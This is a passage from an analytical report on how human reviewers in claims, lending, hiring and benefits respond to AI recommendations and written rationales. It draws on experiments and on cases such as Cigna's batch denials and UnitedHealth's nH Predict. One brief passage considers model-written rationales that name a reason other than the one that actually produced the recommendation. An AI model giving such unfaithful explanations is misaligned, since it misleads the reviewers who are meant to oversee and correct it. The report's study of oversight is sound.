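| GPT-4 recommended a pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation alone accounts for nearly all of the rise in agreement. Adding the rationale clearly raised agreement further only for rejections on subjective grounds, by 11.5 percentage points (p = .006). These rejections made up about 35% of the entries, so in 1,000 applications with the same mix, the rationale would lead to about 41 more such rejections.

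This pattern fits the verifiability theory. A screener can check the application for a prototype, so a paragraph about the prototype adds little. Whether an entry is "good enough" is a judgment the application doesn't settle, so the rationale can influence it more.

The difference may also arise because the recommendation alone had already raised agreement on objective rejections to 82%, which left less room for the rationale to raise it further. The comparison includes only 11 objective and 17 subjective rejections, so a few unusual entries could also produce some of the difference.

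Much of the disagreement on subjective grounds was also about strictness. In interviews, screeners said they often gave an entry the benefit of the doubt if they had no clear reason to reject it. Lane and colleagues set GPT-4 to require a confidence score of 75% on each criterion because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half the entries. They admit that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary. When a rationale persuaded a screener to reject a middling entry, the screener may have adopted the model's threshold without changing their view of the facts.

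Screeners took about the same time to decide in all three conditions, so those who read the rationale probably spent less time on the application. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who had a written explanation similarly opened fewer of the source documents.

The experiment counted MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates as experts. The non-experts were community screeners, all university students or recent graduates. Both groups responded similarly when GPT-4 recommended rejection, but when it recommended a pass, the rationale influenced non-experts more than experts.

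Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. More clicking was associated with more rejection in every condition, though the link was weaker with a rationale (a coefficient of −0.11) than with no AI (−0.39). These estimates do not support their claim that screeners who clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4's objective rejections, especially if they had a rationale. Doubt about an entry could also cause the clicking, so the counts are poor evidence that rationales encourage scrutiny.

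### Whether the rationale improved decisions

Greater agreement with GPT-4 is useful only if GPT-4 was right. For the 2024 version of the paper, judges from MIT Solve rated the entries on four qualities. Screeners who choose well should pass entries with higher ratings than the ones they reject. The table gives the difference in ratings between passed and rejected entries under each condition, calculated from the regression Lane and colleagues report.

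| Gap in rating between passed and rejected entries | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Lane and colleagues found that screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation chose better entries than screeners without AI. They also concluded that this group chose better than screeners who saw a rationale, but the gaps with and without a rationale differ by at most 0.07, less than the margin of error on each estimate, and the rationale group did slightly better on feasibility. All 3,002 decisions concern the same 48 entries, so the ratings contain less information than the number of decisions suggests.

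The conclusion has since changed twice. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported that both AI conditions outperformed screening without AI, and that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in the trade article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a 2026 version's finding that recommendations improved decision quality only when they came without a rationale.

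That version measures quality by agreement with a panel of experts. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a commentary by the technology company Okoone. Screeners agreed more closely with the panel when they saw only the AI's recommendation than when they had no AI, but adding the rationale removed this gain.

All three versions describe 228 screeners and 48 entries, so the conclusion probably changed because the researchers measured quality differently, not because they had new evidence. The rationale did not improve decisions beyond the bare recommendation in any version. The 2025 and 2026 versions differ on whether it cancelled the benefit of the recommendation, so that effect is much less certain.

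Even the cautious reading suggests that the rationale led to mistaken rejections. With two possible outcomes, each extra rejection is either right or wrong by the panel's standard. Assuming the rationale changed little else, about half of the extra rejections were mistakes if the total number of right decisions stayed the same, and more than half were if it fell.

Okoone reports that screeners given a rationale advanced fewer entries that the panel would have rejected, but rejected substantially more entries that the panel would have advanced. A general shift towards strictness would produce the same pattern. At MIT Solve, outside judges will look again at a weak entry that passes screening, but a good entry that fails goes no further. Rejected job applicants usually don't get a second review either.

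Wright describes the 228 participants as experienced evaluators, which makes the result sound more alarming for professional review than it is. More than two-thirds were community screeners, and 113 were undergraduates taking a business course.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

Employers commonly have a person review a hiring model's rejections. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

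To test whether reviewers correct racial bias, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and select three candidates. Most rounds also showed recommendations from a simulated AI, but without rationales, so the experiment did not test the effect of rationales.

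The CVs signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage associations. The researchers used work histories that another group had rated as similar in quality. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI recommended both equally.

In the most biased condition, the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status ones, or the reverse. Participants then favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. They also followed a milder bias, which Wilson and colleagues had based on the behaviour of real language models.

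The candidates were of similar quality, so each choice was defensible, and the 90% figure does not measure how often people accept wrong recommendations. The choices that analysts made with an agent whose preferences came from a coin flip were similarly defensible. The discrimination is visible only when the choices are added up, so a recruiter who checks one shortlist sees qualified people and has no error to catch.

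A rationale could make this worse by supplying an acceptable reason for each choice, such as a candidate's longer experience with customers. It could also help if a recruiter noticed that the model had praised this experience in one candidate and ignored it in another. Noticing this would require comparing rationales across files, a step few workflows include. Repeating the experiment with and without written reasons would show which effect is stronger.

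Wilson and colleagues tested one intervention, having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair concepts, in this case race and social status, and some employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first led participants to select candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often.

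This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants caught more of the AI's errors. They may have become more favourable to one group of candidates without becoming more sceptical of the AI. If the AI already favoured that group, the same shift could add to its bias.

Some participants who considered the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant still followed its bias in certain conditions. In exploratory analyses, previous experience with hiring or with AI made no measurable difference.

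*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, found that recruiters put in less effort when they had better AI. The experiment compared better and worse AI, not advice with and without reasons. The cost-of-checking theory predicts such a result even without a rationale, because checking is less useful when errors are rarer.

### Professionals who saw grades

Professionals followed AI far less in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and 951 participants had help from an AI system.

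The applicants were members of the public who had completed two tasks: adding numbers against the clock, and deciding how much to pay back after receiving a loan. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had added more sums or repaid more money, so they had a financial reason to choose well, unlike the recruiters in many experiments.

They saw a table without prose that listed each applicant's age, education, income, interview result, gender and nationality, with plus and minus signs for how each had affected the overall grade. This was something between a bare recommendation and a rationale. One version of the AI, called "generic", used gender and nationality in its predictions, while the "fair" version ignored both.

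The generic AI's bias was visible. The sample screen shows two plus signs for "male" and two minus signs for "female", and Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it about as often as the fair one.

Participants did not follow either very often. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported a rate of 55% in a conference abstract, barely above the 50% expected from choosing between two applicants at random. Most participants would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. The researchers therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard automated advice, rather than automation bias.

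The AI's bias still affected the results. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair version, while with the generic version participants discriminated against women instead, and also against Italian applicants. A small influence in the same direction on every decision can change the outcome for a whole group, even when reviewers disagree with the AI almost half the time. An employer who measured only the rate of disagreement would think that these reviewers were judging independently.

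*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, an article from the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The evidence supports this for graded tables, but does not show whether the same professionals would have followed a well-written argument more often.

These professionals followed the AI much less than Wilson's participants did, and the reason is unclear. They could see which trait had produced each grade, and in later interviews some doubted that software could rate a job interview at all. They also had no time limit like the four minutes given to Wilson's participants, and the applicants they assessed differed in relevant ways. With so many differences between the experiments, the contrast is weak evidence that professional experience protects against bias.

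### Lenders who chose not to look

Reviewers can also decline to read an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private lender in the United States, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. In the main experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants chose between two unemployed borrowers, one the AI had rated low risk and one it had rated high risk.

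About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of how it reached them. Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were more eager than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

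People paid based on repayment apparently preferred not to learn that the profitable choice was also discriminatory. Participants knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. When Chan replaced this information with arbitrary details, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished.

Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. This is one of the few results in which an explanation made people less compliant. The explanations had this effect because they disclosed a problem with the model, which a model-written rationale may not do.

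The catch rate also depends on who decides which overrides caught an error. Participants were rejecting the AI's profit-maximising recommendation, so a lender interested only in repayment would count some of their decisions as mistakes, while an anti-discrimination regulator might count the same decisions as corrections.

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than others. Such explanations can lead reviewers to suspect a problem with the model without helping them identify which recommendations to reject.

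Chan's second experiment presents the best case for giving loan officers an AI's reasons. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned that the applicant had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate, which is much less worrying than a dismissal.

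This news made the explanation more valuable, because the certificate was a reason to doubt the high-risk label only if the AI had based the label on the gap rather than on something else, such as a history of missed payments. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation after hearing about the certificate. They offered more, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the reasoning step by step.

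The same logic applies to the insurance claim for water damage. If the rationale mentions corrosion, a handler who knows that the corroded pipe is disused can take that into account. A handler who sees only "deny" cannot tell whether the disused pipe matters. Naming the decisive fact lets people combine their own knowledge with the information the model used.

A reviewer can use a rationale to correct a model's mistake only if the stated reason is the real one. A loan officer who reads that an employment gap caused the rejection, and knows that the gap was harmless, will approve the loan. If the model had reacted to missed payments and written about the gap afterwards, the officer has rejected a reason that did not produce the recommendation. Faithfulness therefore matters more in lending than where a reviewer can check the recommendation directly, because the officer cannot look up whether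 a borrower will repay.

According to the Harvard account, Chan's explanations showed how the AI reached its assessment, so they were closer to a disclosure of the model's workings than to a one-sided argument for a decision. Participants also had to ask for them. In many offices the rationale appears on the screen automatically, and reviewers who want to avoid it have to skim past it, which no log would record.

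### Uneven correction in public decisions

Officials may accept or reject advice depending on whom it concerns. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examined "selective adherence", or following advice when it fits a stereotype. Unlike automation bias, in which a reviewer follows recommendations regardless of whom they concern, selective adherence adds the reviewer's prejudice to any errors the system already makes.

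In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Goulas and colleagues reported a similar concern about education. They gave education experts gradings that supposedly came from an AI, and the experts corrected them unevenly.

Neither result concerns the effect of adding written reasons, but both matter for rationales because an average catch rate can hide this kind of unevenness. In an invented example, a benefits office wrongly recommends denial for 100 claimants, 50 from a group that officials tend to suspect of fraud and 50 from a group they tend to trust. Officials catch 20 of the errors in the suspected group and 30 in the trusted one. The overall catch rate is 50%, but it is 40% for the suspected group and 60% for the trusted one.

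A rationale could widen this gap. An official who already suspects a claimant may accept a paragraph about "inconsistencies in the declared income" but question the same paragraph in the file of someone they trust. A rationale could also narrow the gap by directing the official to a payslip that resolves the matter. To test this, researchers would need to put the same wrong recommendation and rationale in files that are identical except for the claimant's group.

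The Joint Research Centre experiment provides some indirect evidence on selective behaviour, but that evidence is less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. In their own analysis, however, professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

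That result is evidence against the idea that any automated recommendation gives people an excuse to act on their prejudices, but it may not apply to written rationales. A manager defending a decision in a meeting could repeat a paragraph about communication skills and local experience, whereas a plus sign beside "German" would be a poor justification. The data analysts who worked with an AI agent repeated its arguments when they had to justify their choices.

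Those analysts are the closest available comparison for officials who weigh evidence about a policy. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes a correct answer, which such judgements lack. But the analysts were not deciding a claimant's case. An official applying eligibility rules has less freedom than an analyst choosing a method, and must also give reasons that hold up on appeal.

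### What carries over to each kind of decision

The MIT Solve experiment is a fairly close match for hiring, because recruiters also read many written applications quickly, apply a list of criteria and reject most people before anyone meets them. Its results suggest that a rationale will have little effect when the model says an applicant lacks a required licence, but will lead to more rejections when it says the applicant is "not a strong fit". An employer could therefore show model-written reasons only for requirements that the recruiter can check in the CV.

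The experiment only partly resembles hiring at work. The screeners worked for a single session of 60 to 90 minutes, those who were paid received a flat $15 to $20, and none had to work with the people they selected. A recruiter who must defend a shortlist to a hiring manager has more reason to look closely at the applicants who pass, but almost no reason to recheck those who fail, because the manager never sees them. Recruiters may therefore follow recommendations to reject more often than the screeners did.

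The MIT Solve results can't simply be added to Wilson's. Bare recommendations already produce 90% agreement with a biased model, so rationales have little room to raise it. Employers would learn more from knowing whether written reasons help recruiters notice a pattern across candidates, but neither experiment had participants look for one.

This group includes lending experiments on explanations, but none compares a model-written rationale with a bare recommendation. Chan's results show that a bank's bonus scheme may affect the review step, but not how much a fluent paragraph would change its loan officers' decisions.

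Such a test is also difficult to score in lending, because a bank learns whether approved borrowers repay but usually never learns whether rejected applicants would have. If rationales lead officers to reject more applicants, as they did for subjective rejections at MIT Solve, most of the resulting mistakes won't appear in the bank's records. An experiment would need cases with known outcomes, such as old loans whose repayment the bank can look up.

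The evidence is thinnest for benefits and other public decisions. Selective adherence is a reason to report catch rates separately for different groups of claimants, whether or not officials see rationales. The effect of the rationales has to be inferred from other fields. MIT Solve's screeners could reject an entry without giving the entrant an explanation, whereas a benefits officer often has to send the claimant a written decision. That duty might lead the officer to read the rationale more carefully, or it might tempt the officer to accept the rationale because it supplies most of the letter.

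Insurance claims combine checkable questions and judgement calls in one file. The MIT Solve results suggest that written reasons increase compliance most on questions that look like judgement calls. The rationale in the water claim made a checkable question look like a judgement call, because it relied on the stains and left out what the invoice showed about the joint.

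## Records of human review in claims, benefits and recruitment

Experiments rarely reproduce ordinary working conditions, such as monthly targets, queues that refill overnight and managers who count closed files. Journalists, courts and official investigators have described these conditions in several offices, but they seldom know which recommendations were wrong. Some of the best-documented cases come from American health insurance.

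### Batch denials at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a system called PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check some claims for tests and treatments. The system compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay, and marks the claim for denial if they don't match. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

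Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, about 40 hours of work at that average pace. A former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 cases in ten seconds. At these speeds a doctor could not have read even a one-sentence rationale for each claim.

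Cigna replied that it built PXDX to pay routine claims faster, and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to deny.

The company's own figures suggest that it wanted the review to be so quick because a proper one would have cost more than the denial saved. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test, which it had until then simply paid for, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

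Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there, described similar pressure in ProPublica's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (2024). Cigna tracked its doctors' time by the minute, and she said the way to meet the targets was to "deny, deny, deny".

ProPublica gave no figure for how often doctors refused to sign a denial, so the 300,000 denials don't give an acceptance rate. It was also unclear how many claims PXDX approved and how many it sent to doctors for denial. No one knows how many of the denials were wrong.

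Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge Cigna's use of its PXDX system because the system had not processed their claims. The evidence came from a Cigna medical officer, who said the company sends a specific letter with every PXDX denial and had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence of their own. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common obstacle in such lawsuits because patients can rarely see how an insurer handled their claim.

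Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge let the other three plaintiffs proceed with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". The parties filed a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that May, and Law360's case-tracking page, *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al*, links the case to a January 2026 article on healthcare AI disputes to watch. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the batch denials were lawful.

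### Predicted discharge dates at UnitedHealth

Reviewers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, saw a prediction instead of a proposed denial. naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home rehabilitation and when the patient should go home. Case managers use the estimate for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to US public health insurance for older people.

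The news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%. The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed a longer stay. UnitedHealth and naviHealth called the tool merely a guide, but employees who departed from its predictions risked losing their jobs, according to STAT's own summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

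A target this tight leaves little room for judgement. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, a total of 1,000 days. If the 1% applies to the total, the manager can allow ten extra days. Giving two patients five more days each would use all ten, and the other 48 would have to leave on schedule unless someone left early.

Such a target also changes the calculation in the cost-of-checking theory, in which a reviewer checks if qL, the expected loss from approving an error, exceeds c, the cost of the check. If correcting an error also brings a penalty T for missing the target, the condition becomes

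q(L − T) > c.

When T is larger than L, a self-interested reviewer has no reason to check, even if checking takes no time or effort. A rationale that pointed to the decisive document would not help, because the reviewer would be worse off if they acted on it.

Patients' families sued in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the surviving legal claims concern contracts. UnitedHealth had told members that clinical staff and physicians would decide their insurance claims, and the plaintiffs say it used nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth says the idea that the tool makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise", and the court has left that question for later.

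The same order could produce better evidence about the review step than the reporting has. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. It also covers the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. These documents may show whether staff who disagreed with the predictions were penalized for it.

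The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

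### Rising denial rates and their causes

The strongest numbers on UnitedHealth come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

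The Minnesota court noted that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict. But the company was also automating other parts of the process in those years, and the Senate staff did not separate the effects of predictive technology from those of human discretion. They found the figures troubling whichever was responsible.

The timing alone proves little, because instructions from managers are also a plausible cause of higher refusal rates. At Humana, another insurer in the report, the refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022. In those years Humana held training sessions where it stressed the cost of these hospitals and urged reviewers to put "surprise questions" to the doctors who recommended them. The Senate staff could not establish how far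 Humana was using automation to deny requests. Humana had also relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 rate unusually low.

Humana also standardised its written reasons well before language models could write them. In 2019 it changed the templates reviewers used to communicate their decisions. A lead medical director called the changes for two kinds of facility "important for denial purposes" and wanted them included so that Humana could better defend a refusal on appeal. The reasons were partly meant to protect decisions after reviewers had made them, and an insurer could use model-written rationales in the same way.

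### Benefits and immigration

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to rate benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those rated riskiest by hand. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received a score but were not told why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

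An official in that position knows only that a computer has flagged a family as suspicious. The file may contain an innocent explanation, but the official can't tell which item needs explaining. A stated reason would have helped here, as it could have helped the loan officers in Chan's experiment. A reason that mentioned nationality might also have exposed the discrimination much earlier.

The model was only one cause of the harm. The tax authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used particular childcare agencies, and it often reclaimed a full year's benefit over a small mistake or a missing receipt. The affair affected tens of thousands of families and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that year for unlawfully using nationality data. Without a count of how often officials cleared families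 the model had flagged, nobody can say how much the manual check corrected.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends which action officials should take on a migrant's case. The design of its screen may discourage officials from rejecting the recommendations. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests, and the *Guardian* reported on them in November 2024. Training manuals suggested that officials only had to click a button and confirm that other systems were up to date to accept a recommendation, but had to write an explanation to reject one.

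Requiring reasons for overrides is sensible because the department can learn from the record. But if officials don't have to give reasons for agreeing with the tool, agreeing is quicker whatever the merits of the case. The government replied that the tool follows fixed rules and helps to prioritise work, and that a person remains accountable for each decision. Neither the manuals nor that reply shows how often officials disagree with the tool.

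An earlier Home Office tool rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly based on nationality, before officials decided them. The department withdrew it in August 2020 in response to a legal challenge, so no court ruled on how much the colours had influenced officials.

The main failure in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which is often discussed alongside these cases, was the lack of any human review. The scheme averaged people's annual income from tax records across the year to calculate whether they had received too much benefit in any fortnight. Officials had previously investigated apparent overpayments themselves, but Robodebt usually sent a demand without an official examining the case, and recipients had to prove it wrong. The government conceded in court in 2019 that debts based only on this averaging were unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

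Robodebt shows what can happen without a reviewer, but it is not evidence of how reviewers behave. A reviewer might not have prevented the errors, because an official whose job was to confirm the averaged income figure would have found the arithmetic correct, even if the claimant did seasonal work and had earned nothing in the fortnights when they claimed benefit.

### Recruiters who could ignore the list

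A study of a live recruitment service gives a more favourable picture of human involvement. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. They contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy.

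To measure whether women and men had an equal chance of being contacted, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means that women were under-represented. For the AI alone, they calculated the ratio as if Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the list.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's to men's chances |
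|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Of these, contacts chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who checked the list did not just contact the people at the top. On the vacancies where they used it, their choices from the list gave a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 if contact had been automatic. They then found a more balanced group through their own searches.

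It is less clear that combining human and AI choices works better than human choice alone. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The ratios of 0.854 and 0.813 are only 0.041 apart, but Kaya and Bogers give the difference as 0.063 in their text. That is the gap between the ratio in the last row of the table and the ratio for recruiters who skipped the list, so the statistical test they report for the main comparison may be unreliable.

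Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio by comparing the people contacted with everyone available in the database, not just those qualified for the job. Women made up a small minority of the CVs for electricians, for example, so a low ratio could partly reflect who had the right training. Jobindex also does not know which candidates employers hired. The figures therefore show that recruiters changed the AI's selection in a direction many employers would want, but not how often they rejected unsuitable candidates.

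These results contrast with the simulated hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time. One difference is that Jobindex recruiters contact nobody by default and must select each person individually. They skipped the list altogether for 37% of vacancies. At Cigna, a single action approved a whole batch.

Workload may matter at Jobindex too. The company tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this explains why the ratios varied from month to month. They did not test this by comparing the ratios with the time recruiters spent.

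### Counting reported incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a trend in overreliance using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, because individual scandals can't show how common it is. They had three language models read 1,339 incident descriptions and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. This left 147 incidents, or 11%, which involved all kinds of AI and not just language models.

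One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The reported figures imply that the researcher accepted 26 of the 37 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance, and found 11 more among the other 63. If those proportions held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 would be genuine and the models would have missed about 208 others, so the true total would be roughly twice the published one.

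That estimate is shaky because Ibrahim and colleagues say that half of the sample came from incidents labelled as overreliance, which does not fit the 37% they report. They recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends. The database also includes only harms that somebody noticed and reported. A lawyer who cites invented cases in court is likely to end up in it, but a claims handler who wrongly approves a denial will appear only if the householder finds out and complains publicly.

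### What an approval rate leaves out

Organisations usually have one number to hand about their reviewers, which is how often they approve the system's recommendations. A very high figure looks like rubber-stamping, but it can also mean that the recommendations are good. With p again as the share of recommendations that are right, and R and W as acceptance when right and when wrong, the approval rate is

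pR + (1 − p)W.

Many combinations of the three give the same result. In this invented example, reviewers in one office read every file, while reviewers in the other reject one file in twenty regardless of its merits.

| Invented example, 1,000 recommendations | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 950 | 800 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 950 | 760 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 190 |
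| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

A change in the refusal rate is just as ambiguous. When UnitedHealth's insurance arm tested a model for sorting requests in 2021, reviews became faster and refusals rose. According to minutes in the Senate documents, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but the same results would appear if the model had led people to refuse valid requests more quickly.

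Time per case is more informative, but only when it is very short. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's figure is strong evidence that its doctors were not checking, though a denial that nobody checked may still be correct. Ten minutes per case would not prove that doctors were checking, because a reviewer can spend that time reading the system's own summary or answering email.

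Appeals reveal some mistakes but miss an unknown number of others. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. ProPublica reported on a congressional letter that cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain other denials, where an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance. Suppose that both figures applied to the same denials and that appeals always reached the right answer. Then 4% of the denials would be known mistakes and 1% would be known to be correct, but nobody would have tested the other 95%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

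Checking a sample of finished cases is a better method. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019. According to the Senate report, 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. The catch rate can't be calculated from this figure, because wrong recommendations that reviewers had overturned would not be among the refusals. Measuring it would require seeded errors.

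### Pressure without persuasive prose

None of the reviewers in these cases is known to have read a persuasive argument from a language model. Cigna's doctors worked from a batch of mismatched codes, naviHealth's staff from a number of days, Dutch officials from a risk score, and Jobindex's recruiters from a list of candidates. No lawsuit or official inquiry from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured review in an office where a language model wrote the reasons for denial. These cases show that review can become perfunctory without fluent rationales, but they can't show whether such rationales make it worse.

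Working conditions and software design encouraged reviewers to agree in these cases. Cigna gave its doctors scorecards, naviHealth required its staff to keep close to an algorithm's prediction, and the Home Office made agreeing take less typing than disagreeing. Incentives can also affect a recommendation before any reviewer sees it. ProPublica reported that EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that reviews treatment requests for many insurers, can adjust its algorithm to produce more denials, and that under some contracts it earns more when it cuts spending further. A reviewer may approve 99% of such recommendations without having been persuaded by them.

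The experiments are more relevant to offices where reviewers still have enough time and freedom to disagree. If reviewers already accept nearly every wrong recommendation because they have no time to check, a rationale can't raise the share they accept by much. Removing the rationale wouldn't lower it much either, unless the reviewers also got more time or a looser target.

Fluent rationales could also make perfunctory review harder to detect. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, became suspicious of Cigna's refusal to pay for his $350 blood test partly because the letter was so vague. He kept appealing, and seven months after the test an outside doctor ruled that it had been necessary. A language model could have written a letter about his symptoms and test results just as quickly, and he might then have assumed that somebody had read his file.

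Rationales may also change reviewers' workload. When UnitedHealth's insurance arm tested machine assistance for reviewing requests, the average review became six to ten minutes shorter, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. Managers could let reviewers spend the saved time on difficult files, or they could raise the daily target. If the target rises, reviewers may have less time for the original documents than they did before they received rationales. Experiments with a fixed number of cases cannot detect this effect.

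## What reviewers report about their own checking

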